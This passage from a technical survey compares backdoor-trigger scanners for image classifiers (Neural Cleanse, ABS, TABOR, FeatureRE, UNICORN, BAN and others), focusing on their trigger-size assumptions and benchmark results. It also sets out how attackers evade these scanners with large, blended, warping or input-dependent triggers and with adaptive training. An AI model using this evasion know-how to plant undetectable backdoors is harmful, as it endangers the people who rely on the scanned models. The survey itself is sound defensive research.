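A scanner can also use trigger size to decide whether to flag a label. Neural Cleanse compares the norm of each label's reverse-engineered trigger with those of the other labels, while K-Arm compares the smallest norm with a fixed threshold. Both scanners can therefore reconstruct a large trigger perfectly and still judge the model clean.

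Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, compare nine detection methods in a table with a column for whether each depends on trigger size. They mark Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, TABOR and a 2020 test by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis as dependent. They mark ABS, their own two detectors and two detectors trained on collections of models as independent.

The column records only whether a scanner's verdict depends on trigger size. It lists ABS as independent even though its search has a preset size limit, and it lists the two detectors by Wang, Zhang and colleagues as independent even though both penalise mask size. The table is correct by that definition, but a reader could easily take "independent" to mean that a scanner finds triggers of any size.

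According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the 2020 test by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis uses a search similar to Neural Cleanse's, and its result depends on the strength of the recovered perturbation. It therefore still assumes that the attacker's change is small, but it measures the size of a perturbation instead of a mask.

### DeepInspect

Neural Cleanse needs clean images for its search, and a buyer may not have any. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs substitute images from the model itself. For each class, the scanner adjusts an input until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence. According to Chen and colleagues, the user needs only the model's confidence scores, input dimensions and number of labels.

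DeepInspect then trains a second network, called a generator, to produce triggers. The generator *G* takes a random vector *z* and a target label *t* and returns a pattern, which the scanner adds to an image *x*. The aim is

*f*(*x* + *G*(*z*, *t*)) = *t*

DeepInspect uses one generator for all the labels, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each. Using a single generator saves time only when there are many labels. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on a model with 10 labels and 1.2 times faster with 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 labels and up to 9.7 times faster with 2,622.

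The generator's training loss has three terms. The first falls as the model gives label *t* more probability, and the second keeps the altered images hard to tell apart from the unaltered ones. The third is a penalty on size:

max(0, |*G*(*z*, *t*)| − threshold)

Here |*G*(*z*, *t*)| is the L1 norm of the added pattern, and the user chooses the threshold. The penalty is zero for patterns below the threshold and grows steadily above it. The threshold is therefore a soft preset limit, and shrinking a pattern that is already below it does not reduce this term. Chen and colleagues weight the three terms so that the generated triggers work at least 95% of the time.

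To reach its verdict, DeepInspect uses the same penalty to measure trigger size and looks for labels with unusually low values. It takes the constant 1.4826 and the cut-off of 2 from Neural Cleanse, but measures the spread only among labels below the median. This is sensible because the norms of clean labels may not spread equally in both directions, and only low values matter for detection.

When the penalty serves as the statistic, the choice of threshold can affect the verdict as well as the search. Every pattern below the threshold has a penalty of zero. If the user set the threshold so high that most labels' patterns fell below it, the median would also be zero, and no label could stand out as unusually low.

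DeepInspect, like Neural Cleanse, assumes that the infected label needs a much smaller change than the others. But it adds a pattern to the image instead of overwriting pixels through a mask, and it measures the spread of change sizes across labels differently. Guo, Wang and colleagues, who developed TABOR, therefore go too far when they say that the two methods have exactly the same objective and outlier test.

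Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored models with triggers covering about 1% to 7% of the image. All five scored above 2, and the matching clean models scored below 2. They separately tested square triggers of different sizes on traffic signs. DeepInspect detected every size, but Neural Cleanse missed the squares of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, the largest of which covers 25% of the image.

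This does not show that DeepInspect has a higher size limit in general. Both scanners worked from reconstructed images, which Neural Cleanse was not designed for. Neural Cleanse missed even the 2 × 2 square, which is not a large trigger, so poor images probably caused at least some of the failures. Chen and colleagues found that the two scanners performed about equally well on clean images. They also list large triggers as a problem for future work.

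DeepInspect still needs enough clean labels for comparison. Chen and colleagues trained digit recognisers in which one trigger led to a label drawn at random from a set of three, five or seven targets. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five targets but missed it with seven. With seven targets, most of the ten labels were infected, so the median came from an infected label.

### TABOR

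In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept the mask and pattern from Neural Cleanse but changed the penalties, the treatment of the reversed trigger and the statistic used to decide whether a model has a backdoor. The 2019 version covers only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image. They excluded triggers in the middle because these could cover the object and change how a person reads the picture, as when a sticky note hides the number on a speed-limit sign. This assumption is reasonable for a cautious attacker, but attackers can place triggers outside the corners.

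In the later version, the search minimises the classification loss plus two penalties:

λ₁·*E*(*M*) + λ₂·*E*((1 − *M*)·Δ)

*M* is the mask, Δ is the pattern, and *E* is the elastic net, which adds the L1 norm of a set of values to its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The first penalty favours small masks. The second penalises any colour in the pattern outside the mask.

The second penalty also discourages combining a weak mask with an extreme colour. In the earlier example of brightening a grey pixel, this combination had a penalty of 0.32 in Neural Cleanse instead of 1. TABOR adds 0.68 for the unused part of the pattern if colours run from 0 to 1, the two weights are equal and only the L1 parts count. The total is then 1, the same as for overwriting the pixel. The mask's norm should therefore be a better guide to how many pixels the reversed trigger changes.

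TABOR next removes the parts of the reversed trigger that do not contribute to the prediction. Using a method from explainable AI, it adds the reversed trigger to clean images, then searches for a second mask that blanks out as much of each image as possible while the model still predicts the target label. If the trigger causes the prediction, the second mask should keep the trigger and discard almost everything else.

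The final score for a label is

log((|*M*| − |*M̂*|) / *d*²) − log(success rate)

where |*M*| is the norm of the original mask, |*M̂*| is the norm of the pruned mask and *d*² is the number of pixels in the image. The success rate is the share of clean images that the reversed trigger sends to the target label. A low score is suspicious, because it means that pruning removed little and the trigger works reliably. TABOR then applies the MAD outlier test to these scores instead of to the norms.

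Suppose the reversed trigger for an infected label on a 32 × 32 image has a norm of 20, a pruned norm of 16 and a success rate of 99%. Its score is about −5.5. A clean label whose trigger has a norm of 80, a pruned norm of 40 and a success rate of 70% scores about −2.9, so the infected label's score is clearly lower.

A large trigger can also get a low score. With a norm of 200, a pruned norm of 190 and the same 99% success rate, the score is about −4.6, even though the mask is much larger than the clean label's. But if pruning cuts the same mask from 200 to 100, the score rises to about −2.3, and the infected label appears less suspicious than the clean one. The score depends on how much area the pruning removes, and a large trigger has more area that may be redundant. TABOR therefore relies less on trigger size than Neural Cleanse does, but size can still affect its results.

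### How much the new score contributes

In Guo, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 100 backdoored models, Neural Cleanse flagged the correct label and no others in 38 models. Using the new score with the Neural Cleanse search raised that number to 81, and the complete TABOR method raised it to 89. The new score accounts for 43 of the 51 additional correct verdicts.

The better search matters more if the aim is to avoid missing the infected label. TABOR flagged that label in all 100 models, while the new score with the Neural Cleanse search flagged it in 82. TABOR also flagged some clean labels in 11 of the models. Guo, Wang and colleagues accept this because their repair procedure treats every flagged label, so the extra flags only cause unnecessary retraining.

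They also measured how closely each reversed trigger overlapped the attacker's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, the average overlap was 0.11 for Neural Cleanse and 0.42 for TABOR. On the two face datasets, TABOR averaged only 0.26 and 0.27. Its detection results on these models were still nearly all correct, so a scanner can identify an infected label without recovering the trigger accurately.

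The difference in repair results between Neural Cleanse and TABOR may come mostly from missed backdoors rather than less accurate triggers. After repair, the attackers' triggers still worked 45.8% of the time on the traffic-sign models when Neural Cleanse used the new score, compared with 1.5% for TABOR. But Neural Cleanse with the new score had missed nine of the 20 backdoors. If those models went unrepaired, they would account for about 45 percentage points of the 45.8%. In that case, the triggers from Neural Cleanse were good enough for repair whenever the scanner recognised them.

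On ImageNet, the same calculation gives an average success rate of about 19% on the models it did identify, compared with 5.8% for TABOR, so more accurate triggers may have helped on larger images. The size of all these gains depends on the baseline, and the doubts about how the benchmark ran Neural Cleanse apply here too.

TABOR's search is two to three times slower than that of Neural Cleanse. Guo, Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could evade TABOR with a very large trigger or one that covers the main object. They argue that a person or a simple filter would notice such images, but they expect some attackers to try it anyway. As a fallback, they suggest dropping the new penalties and keeping the score. This would remove the pressure towards small masks that TABOR adds, but the benchmark found that this version had a lower detection rate.

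### ABS and its size limit

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) looks for the backdoor inside the network before it tries to reconstruct a trigger. It is named after the practice of applying a current to part of the brain and observing the response. Liu and colleagues reason that training on poisoned images makes the network treat the trigger as a strong feature of the target label, and that some neuron must represent this feature.

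ABS runs the network on a clean image and picks one neuron. It holds the other neurons in that layer at their original values, varies the chosen neuron's activation and records the output for each label. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the output for "car" is 0.1. When ABS raises the activation to 70, the output for "car" rises to 1.2 and the model's prediction changes.

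An ordinary neuron can also raise a label's output, so ABS looks for an effect that is consistent across images and specific to one label. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest increase across all the clean images, which excludes neurons that raise the label only on some of them. It then ranks the neurons by the gap between the label they raise most and the runner-up, and normally keeps the ten with the largest gaps. One clean neuron in a CIFAR-10 model raised labels 0 and 7 by similar amounts, probably because it represented a feature that the two classes shared.

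ABS can make a clean neuron look suspicious by giving it an activation that no real image would produce. In one digit recogniser, a clean neuron and a compromised one responded similarly to stimulation. But no image in the dataset raised the clean neuron's activation above 1.8, which was too low to have any effect, while an image containing the trigger raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

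ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each suspect. It searches for a mask and pattern that minimise

*w*₁·(change in the other neurons) − *w*₂·(activation of the suspect neuron) + *w*₃·|*m*|

The weights *w* set the importance of each term. The search has to raise the suspect neuron's activation while leaving the rest of the layer nearly unchanged, which is usually impossible for a clean neuron because it shares its inputs with others. The last term penalizes the size of the mask, and the program adds a second, much heavier penalty if |*m*| exceeds a preset maximum.

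ABS measures how often the reconstructed trigger works on clean images that were not used to build it. It flags the model if this success rate is an outlier compared with the rates for triggers built from 100 randomly chosen neurons. The comparison does not use the trigger's size, which is why Liu and colleagues can describe ABS as "trigger size agnostic" and why the comparison table by Wang, Zhang and colleagues marks it as independent of size.

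Results in the appendix to the ABS paper show that this description applies only to the verdict. Liu and colleagues varied both the attacker's trigger and the preset maximum on CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rate of the reconstructed trigger for four of the seven maximum sizes they tried:

| Maximum mask size | 2% trigger | 4% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
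| 2% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 23% | 13% | 15% | 25% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 58% | 40% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the other experiments in the ABS paper used a maximum trigger size of 6% of the image. With that setting, the patterns ABS built for triggers covering 14% or more of the image had success rates between 33% and 58%. Patterns it built for clean CIFAR-10 models reached 60% to 80% in the worst cases, so these backdoored models would not have stood out. Although ABS's verdict does not depend on trigger size, its search is limited by size, and a user who leaves the maximum at 6% can expect it to miss many large triggers.

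The size limit is not sharp. ABS reconstructed 10% triggers perfectly with a maximum trigger size of 6%, probably because part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. It also did better on 19% triggers than on 14% ones, so factors other than size matter too.

Setting the maximum to 25% solves the problem for these backdoored models, but a high maximum also caused most of ABS's false alarms in the *EX-RAY* tests.

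### What ABS assumes instead

ABS does not use trigger size to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Instead, it assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label's output. It also assumes that each target label has only one trigger, and that this trigger works on nearly any image.

Liu and colleagues tested the one-neuron assumption with three attacks designed to spread the backdoor across many neurons. The first trained the network to make activations within a layer as similar as possible. The second reduced the average difference between activations on clean and triggered images, and the third reduced the largest. ABS still detected all the models, but it had to examine 40 suspect neurons instead of ten.

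The attackers in this test stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, or when they had nearly eliminated the difference they were trying to reduce. This is good evidence that ABS withstands simple attempts to hide the compromised neuron. Liu and colleagues say that a backdoor in which several neurons have to act together could still defeat the method. ABS could stimulate groups of neurons, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

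The trigger needs to work on every class because a 100% success rate on only one class is much weaker evidence of a backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on source-specific backdoors by planting ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, each of which turned one class into the next. ABS reconstructed working triggers for nine of the ten, but in a clean model it also found a pattern resembling antlers that turned every test image from one class into a deer.

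In the main tests, ABS separated 177 backdoored models from 144 clean ones very well. Most of the triggers it reconstructed for backdoored models worked on every test image, and the lowest reported success rate for a backdoored image classifier was 90%. The highest rate for a clean model was 80%, which only two of the 20 clean models in that group reached. However, each CIFAR-10 scan used only ten images, so a single image can account for the difference between 80% and 90%.

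Liu and colleagues compare ABS with Neural Cleanse under the heading of detection accuracy, but they report a different measure for each scanner. For Neural Cleanse, they report the share of backdoored models in which the scanner flagged the target label. For ABS, they report the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers. An ABS figure of 98% therefore does not mean that ABS detected 98% of the models. Its true detection rate was probably also high, since nearly all the individual success rates were well above those for clean models.

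Success rates also need to be compared with those of similar models. Liu and colleagues used ABS to scan 30 models of unknown origin from a public repository, half of which estimated a person's age group and half their gender. One age model had a pattern that forced 88% of test images into the group from 25 to 32, while no other age model exceeded 57%. One gender model had a pattern that worked on 86% of images, but several other gender models exceeded 75%. The age model is therefore more suspicious, although nobody knows whether either model contained a planted backdoor.

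### Comparing two routes to the same label

Wang, Zhang and colleagues base their first detector, data-limited TND, on the idea that different searches will find the same shortcut in a backdoored network. It needs a few clean images from each class. For every label *k*, it runs two kinds of search and checks whether the results affect the network in the same way.

One search looks for a single pattern that changes the model's prediction for every image outside class *k* but not for images in class *k*. The changed images can receive any new label. If *k* is the target label, the attacker's trigger meets both conditions, because it changes the prediction for other images to *k* and should not change it for images already in *k*.

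The other search finds a separate pattern for each image that makes the model label that image *k*. In a clean model, these patterns can use whatever is easiest to change in each image, but in a backdoored model, many of them should end up using the trigger's shortcut.

The detector then takes the activations that the two altered versions of each image produce in the network's second-to-last layer and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of activations have the same proportions and 0 if they are orthogonal. In an example model, the similarities for the target label were mostly close to 1, while those for other labels were spread around 0. The verdict depends on whether a chosen percentile of the similarities, such as the median, exceeds a threshold.

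Both searches penalize the size of the mask. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the scan with different penalty weights, since the trigger may not be small. A heavy penalty could lead the single-image searches to ordinary adversarial changes that are smaller than the trigger. The two kinds of search would then find different changes, and the similarity would be low even for the target label.

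They tested the method on 85 clean and 85 backdoored models, with triggers that included dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector correctly classified 84 of the clean models and 82 of the backdoored ones, compared with 54 and 48 for Neural Cleanse. At thresholds from 0.54 to 0.896, the detector still recognised more than 76.5% of backdoored models and cleared more than 82% of clean ones, so the threshold affects the results but does not have to be exact.

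These results support the idea of a shared shortcut, but they do not isolate the effect of trigger size. The detector received only five clean images per class, or two for traffic signs. If Neural Cleanse had the same few images, it would have performed worse, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well each method works with little data.

### Starting from noise

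The second detector, data-free TND, needs no clean images. It starts from random images or noise and changes them to make the neurons in the second-to-last layer as active as possible. The search also adjusts how much each neuron counts, so it can focus on a few that respond especially strongly. A penalty again discourages large masks.

For each label *k*, the detector measures the average increase in the model's raw score:

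*L*ₖ = average of (*f*ₖ(altered image) − *f*ₖ(original image))

The search does not aim for a particular label. If the altered images raise one label's score much more than the others, the detector treats that label as the target. It therefore assumes the backdoor has created neurons that are easy to activate strongly and favour one label. In several backdoored models, the changes to the noise also resembled the attacker's trigger, though sometimes with a different colour or position.

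Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this version on ten clean and ten backdoored models and reported a score of 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. Twenty models are too few to establish such a high score precisely. The result is still notable because this method can work from noise, while Neural Cleanse needs images of some kind.

Both detectors replace the size comparison but still need a strong shortcut, so they do worse when the backdoor is unreliable. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned training images from 10% to 0.5%, the average attack success rate fell from 99% to 30%. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.82 for the version with clean images and to 0.70 for the version without them.

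### Learning from other models

A detector can also learn from examples to recognize backdoored models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe two such methods, MNTD and universal litmus patterns (ULPs). Both train a detector on clean and backdoored networks, and ULPs learn a set of input patterns at the same time. To scan a new model, the user applies the trained detector, which does not have to reconstruct or measure a trigger.

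These methods assume that the example models resemble the one under examination. Training every network in the collection takes a lot of computing power. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also question whether a detector trained this way would work on a different kind of network. Similarly, a detector trained only on models with small patches may fail on large ones, even though it does not explicitly measure trigger size.

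MM-BD assumes that the infected label has an unusually large margin, rather than that the trigger is small. Enlarging the trigger would not necessarily reduce that margin. MM-BD also needs neither a reconstructed trigger nor example models.

### Sizes tested and stated limits

The table groups scanners by how they use trigger size. It covers those that reconstruct a trigger or search for an altered image. The percentages refer to the area the attacker altered.

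| Scanner | Year | Role of size | Trigger sizes tested | Limits stated by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2019 | Search penalty and verdict | 1.6% to 25% on traffic signs, up to 39% on faces | Large triggers can escape |
| DeepInspect | 2019 | Search penalty with a preset threshold, and verdict | About 1% to 7% in the main tests, up to at least 25% on traffic signs | Large triggers and multiple targets need further work |
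| ABS | 2019 | Search penalty and preset maximum | 2% to 25% on CIFAR-10 | One neuron must be enough to reveal the backdoor |
| TABOR | 2019–2020 | Search penalty, with the pruned area in the verdict | Varied in the main tests, with separate tests at 3% and 6% | Large triggers and triggers over the main object can escape |
| TND, both versions | 2020 | Search penalty only | Small shapes and watermarks | One version needs clean images from every class |

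Only Wang and colleagues report a test with a trigger covering more than 25% of the image. The main results for TABOR and TND combine triggers of different sizes, so they do not give a size at which detection starts to fail. The size at which ABS starts to fail depends on its preset maximum trigger size, so an ABS scan result is hard to interpret without that setting.

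## Triggers that cover or transform the whole image

Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, TABOR and ABS all search for a fixed pattern that a mask places on the image. Attackers can instead blend a faint picture into the whole image, apply a photo filter, warp the image slightly or generate a different trigger for every input. Some of these triggers fit the mask model but cause problems because they have a large norm, while others do not fit it at all.

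### What a mask can and cannot reproduce

Suppose an attacker blends a pattern into a 32 × 32 traffic-sign image at a ratio of 10%. On a scale of 0 to 255, no pixel changes by more than 25.5, and most change by much less. The difference is hard to see. To reproduce it exactly, Neural Cleanse needs a mask value of 0.1 at every pixel, which gives an L1 norm of

0.1 × 1,024 = 102.4

In the sample traffic-sign model, the cut-off was about 38 and the median norm was about 64. A reversed trigger with this norm would make it seem harder to force inputs into the infected label than into most clean labels.

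The search may still find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, as it evidently did in one large test. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 60 CIFAR-10 models with a trigger of random noise blended in at 20%. A mask that reproduced this trigger exactly would have a norm of about 205, yet Neural Cleanse flagged 59 of these models and none of the 60 clean ones. Part of the noise, applied more strongly, was presumably enough to activate the backdoor. Blending a fixed pattern over the whole image therefore does not reliably evade the size test.

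The mask formula, *x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ, cannot reproduce some photo filters, even with a mask over the entire image. The values of *m* and Δ at a given pixel are the same for every image. Suppose two images have values of 50 and 200 at the same pixel, and a filter that raises contrast changes them to 30 and 220. The filter widens the gap between the two values from 150 to 190, but the formula cannot widen it because it multiplies the gap by 1 − *m*, which is never more than 1.

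A warping attack such as WaNet shifts parts of the image by small distances, so a pixel's new value depends on its neighbours. The edge of a wing therefore changes much more than a patch of plain sky. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the image, so a pixel may become lighter or darker depending on its original value. Input-dependent attacks use a neural network to generate a new pattern for each image. One such attack was designed to make each pattern unique, and its evaluation tested whether a pattern made for one image would work on another.

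Neural Cleanse still returns a mask for every label in models with whole-image triggers, but the reversed trigger often works poorly. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse with ten clean images per class and tested the reversed triggers on new images. The reversed triggers forced the target label on 92% of images when the original trigger was a patch and 91% when it was blended, but on only 64% to 74% for three photo filters, 62% for a warp and 56% for reduced colours.

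The detection results from Xu, Liu and colleagues follow roughly the same order. Neural Cleanse flagged 34 of 60 models with warping triggers, 9 of 60 with colour-reduction triggers and none of 60 with input-dependent triggers. The result for warps is better than you would expect from the mask formula. Apparently, a network trained on warped images sometimes also learns to respond to a fixed pattern that nobody planted.

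### FeatureRE: looking for a consistent effect inside the network

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a trigger with no fixed pattern in the pixels should still have a fixed effect inside the network. Their scanner, FeatureRE, splits the network after its last convolutional layer into a part that turns an image into features and a part that turns those features into a label. A trigger that works on every image must affect the features strongly enough to determine the label, whatever else the image shows.

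The paper examined six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, each with a different attack, including patches, filters, warps and input-dependent triggers. In each model, it measured the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar activations in these neurons, while clean images did not. The remaining features could vary with the image's content. Points that share some coordinates and vary in the others lie on a flat surface, so the paper describes the backdoor as a hyperplane in feature space.

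For each suspected target label, FeatureRE learns an image transformation and a feature mask together. The transformation is a neural network that takes an image and returns an altered version, so it can represent a filter or a warp as well as a patch. The feature mask *m* marks the features that are supposed to carry the backdoor. Let *a* be the features of a clean image and *t* the average values of the marked features over the transformed images. The scanner then adjusts the transformation and the mask until the second part of the network assigns the suspected label to

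(1 − *m*)·*a* + *m*·*t*

The scanner applies the Neural Cleanse formula to features instead of pixels. It overwrites some of a clean image's features with fixed values and checks whether the label changes.

A neural network is flexible enough to turn almost any picture into almost any other, so the search needs limits. FeatureRE uses three:

- The transformed image must stay close to the original, as measured by the mean squared difference between them.
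- The marked features must have nearly the same values in all the transformed images.
- The feature mask can cover at most 5% of the feature space by default.

FeatureRE adds a penalty to the loss when its search exceeds a limit. After the search, it flags a label if overwriting the marked features makes the model assign that label to more than 80% of clean images. It does not compare labels, so it does not need most labels to be clean.

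The table shows how many of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models each scanner detected. The FeatureRE paper left Neural Cleanse out of its comparison, so the Neural Cleanse figures come from *UNICORN*, a paper by the same group. The two papers report the same K-Arm counts wherever they overlap, which suggests that they used the same models.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
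| Patch | 19 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 2 | 13 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp | 8 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-dependent | Not tested | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| False alarms on 20 clean models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ABS did better than the other older scanners on filter triggers, but it missed most of the input-dependent ones. FeatureRE was the only one of the four scanners that worked about equally well on every kind of trigger.

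Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested FeatureRE against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the model to break the consistent pattern in its features. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%. They take this drop as evidence that an effective backdoor cannot easily avoid the pattern, though a buyer with no clean model to compare it with might still accept 87.4% accuracy.

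### UNICORN: searching for the right representation

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but does not assume that the trigger is a patch of pixels. It first converts the image into another representation, applies the mask there and then converts the result back:

*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*)·φ(*x*) + *m*·*t*)

Here φ is the conversion, φ⁻¹ reverses it, and *t* is the pattern in the new representation. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary Neural Cleanse formula. Ideally, some conversion turns a filter or warp trigger into a fixed pattern. The right conversion is not known in advance, so UNICORN trains one neural network to approximate φ and another to approximate φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

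UNICORN's search has four limits. Converting an image and then converting it back must return nearly the same image. The triggered image must look similar to the original, and the mask can cover at most 10% of the converted image. Finally, UNICORN takes some of the network's inner features, 10% by default, from a triggered image and combines them with the remaining features of a different clean image. The model should still predict the target label, because a real backdoor works whatever the rest of the picture shows.

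Without this last test, the average success rate of the reversed triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one type of network. But adding the same test to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy on photo-filter triggers only from 52.5% to 55%. Neural Cleanse was still searching among pixel patterns, which did not include the trigger.

UNICORN flags a label if the trigger it reverse-engineers for that label works on more than 90% of images. It detected 19 of 20 patch triggers, all 20 photo filters and 18 of 20 warps, and falsely flagged one of 20 clean models. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

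Other publications quote an average attack success rate of 95.60% for UNICORN, and Reese and colleagues cite it to support calling the method a robust solution. This figure measures how often the reversed triggers worked in backdoored models, so it is not a detection rate. A search that is flexible enough will also find triggers that work in clean models, in which case a high success rate does not indicate a backdoor.

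Xu, Liu and colleagues found that UNICORN, with its default settings, flagged every model they tried, including the clean ones. FeatureRE's default settings missed even simple patches. They changed the limits for both scanners before comparing them with their own scanner. A user scanning an unknown model would not have labelled models to check the settings against.

### BTI-DBF: separating features before searching

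FeatureRE and UNICORN both treat each label in turn as the suspected target. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced BTI-DBF in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. It avoids this repetition by first separating the features the model uses for ordinary classification from those that carry the backdoor.

As Xu, Liu and colleagues describe the method, it begins by learning a feature mask *m*. The model should classify clean images correctly when it uses only the features in *m* and incorrectly when it uses only the rest. In symbols, the search minimises

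(error using *m*) − (error using 1 − *m*)

The features in *m* are then the benign ones, and the remaining features are the suspected backdoor features. In the second step, BTI-DBF trains a network to generate triggers that leave an image's benign features nearly unchanged but greatly change its backdoor features. The method does not require a fixed pattern, a small patch or a known target label.

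The first step has an easy but useless solution, in which the mask marks every feature as benign. The model then classifies well with *m* and badly with 1 − *m*, but only because 1 − *m* removes every feature. The search often returned this solution for simple triggers. In an example with a 3 × 3 patch, the mask had a norm of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, leaving less than 2% for the backdoor.

BTI-DBF needed a size limit to work on the simplest backdoors. The original version had no such limit in its separation step, and it detected only 5 of 20 models with patch triggers, none of 20 with blended triggers and 7 of 20 with warps, but 39 of 40 with input-dependent triggers or reduced colours. When Xu, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the mask, these figures rose to 18, 20, 18 and 40 respectively.

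### BAN: disturbing the model's weights

BAN combines the corrected feature separation with a test of how the model behaves when its weights change. It first makes small changes to the weights and biases of all the neurons, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. These errors should be spread over many labels in a clean model but fall more often on the target label in a backdoored model, because there the changes also disturb the neurons that connect the trigger to its target.

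This test alone gave inconsistent results between runs. BAN therefore also learns a feature mask and removes the benign features from the disturbed model. If the remaining features send a large share of clean images to one label, the scanner reports a backdoor with that label as the target. The search needs clean images numbering 1% of the training set (about 500 for CIFAR-10), but does not reconstruct a trigger or search each label separately. On 200 ImageNet classes, a scan took about 19 minutes, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF.

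The comparison in *BAN* covers three types of network on CIFAR-10, with 20 models for each trigger and network. Adding up the three networks gives these numbers of flagged models out of 60:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
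| Input-dependent | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colours | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean models (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse detected patches and blended noise better than FeatureRE, UNICORN and the corrected BTI-DBF, and it had no false alarms. A user who switches from Neural Cleanse to one of these newer scanners would detect more unusual triggers but miss more of the simple ones. BAN did well on every kind of trigger, but its developers chose the settings for all five scanners and probably tuned their own more carefully.

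BAN also requires a careful choice of weight for the penalty on the feature mask, which was 0.75 in these tests. Too low a weight brings back the useless solution, and the right value may differ for another network or set of images. In an example on CIFAR-10, the mask's norm fell from 7,898 at a weight of 0.7 to 597 at 0.8. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest using the norm to choose the weight, which can be done without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

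### Results from 2025 and 2026

Feature-space inversion has performed much worse in recent tests by developers of other defences than in *BAN* (2024). *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a defence without inversion, argues that defences based on reconstructing triggers have intrinsic limitations. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* tested several scanners on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. The models covered four image datasets and twelve network architectures, and the ten attacks included patches, blended patterns, warps and input-dependent triggers.

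FeatureRE detected 43.67% of the backdoored models and flagged 12.86% of the clean ones. Its detection rate was 27% on CIFAR-10, far below the 90% or more in its own paper. The table compares it with Neural Cleanse:

| Images | Neural Cleanse: detected | FeatureRE: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (patches only) | 100% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 27% |
| Traffic signs | 54% | 37% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70% | 69% |

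The paper gives a total of 45.33% for Neural Cleanse, but the results for the four image datasets add up to about 58%. By either figure, Neural Cleanse did at least as well as the newer FeatureRE, even though most of the attacks did not use a fixed pattern.

The comparison favored Neural Cleanse more than a real scan would. The researchers adjusted its detection threshold for each combination of network and images to get the best performance, using extra models known to be clean or backdoored. To save time on the traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, they also searched only the suspected target label, which they say made little difference to accuracy. These choices may explain why Neural Cleanse did so well on triggers outside its mask model, but they do not explain why FeatureRE missed more than half of the backdoors.

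FeatureRE is also slow. It took an average of 3.7 hours per model, and a full scan of a Tiny ImageNet model with 200 classes took about 14 hours.

The paper's own scanner, DFBScanner, had the best results in this benchmark. It examines the weights in the network's last layer instead of searching for a trigger, and looks for a label whose weights are unusual in any of several ways. In its best configuration, it detected 97.17% of the backdoored models with a false alarm rate of 0.95%, taking about a millisecond per model. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the backdoored models, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

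DFBScanner needs example models to learn what normal weights look like. The researchers trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to configure the scanners, and the best version of DFBScanner used separate settings for each combination of network and image dataset. The method therefore suits a platform that checks thousands of similar models better than a buyer with one unusual model. Even with these separate settings, DFBScanner detected only 66% of the backdoors in a small network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10.

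The benchmark did not include UNICORN, BTI-DBF or BAN, so their strongest results still come from the papers that introduced them or, for UNICORN and BTI-DBF, from the BAN paper.

### Whether the size assumption has gone or moved

FeatureRE and UNICORN do not assume that a trigger covers few pixels, but they set similar limits in other spaces. FeatureRE limits the backdoor to 5% of the feature space, and UNICORN limits it to 10% of the converted image and 10% of the inner features.

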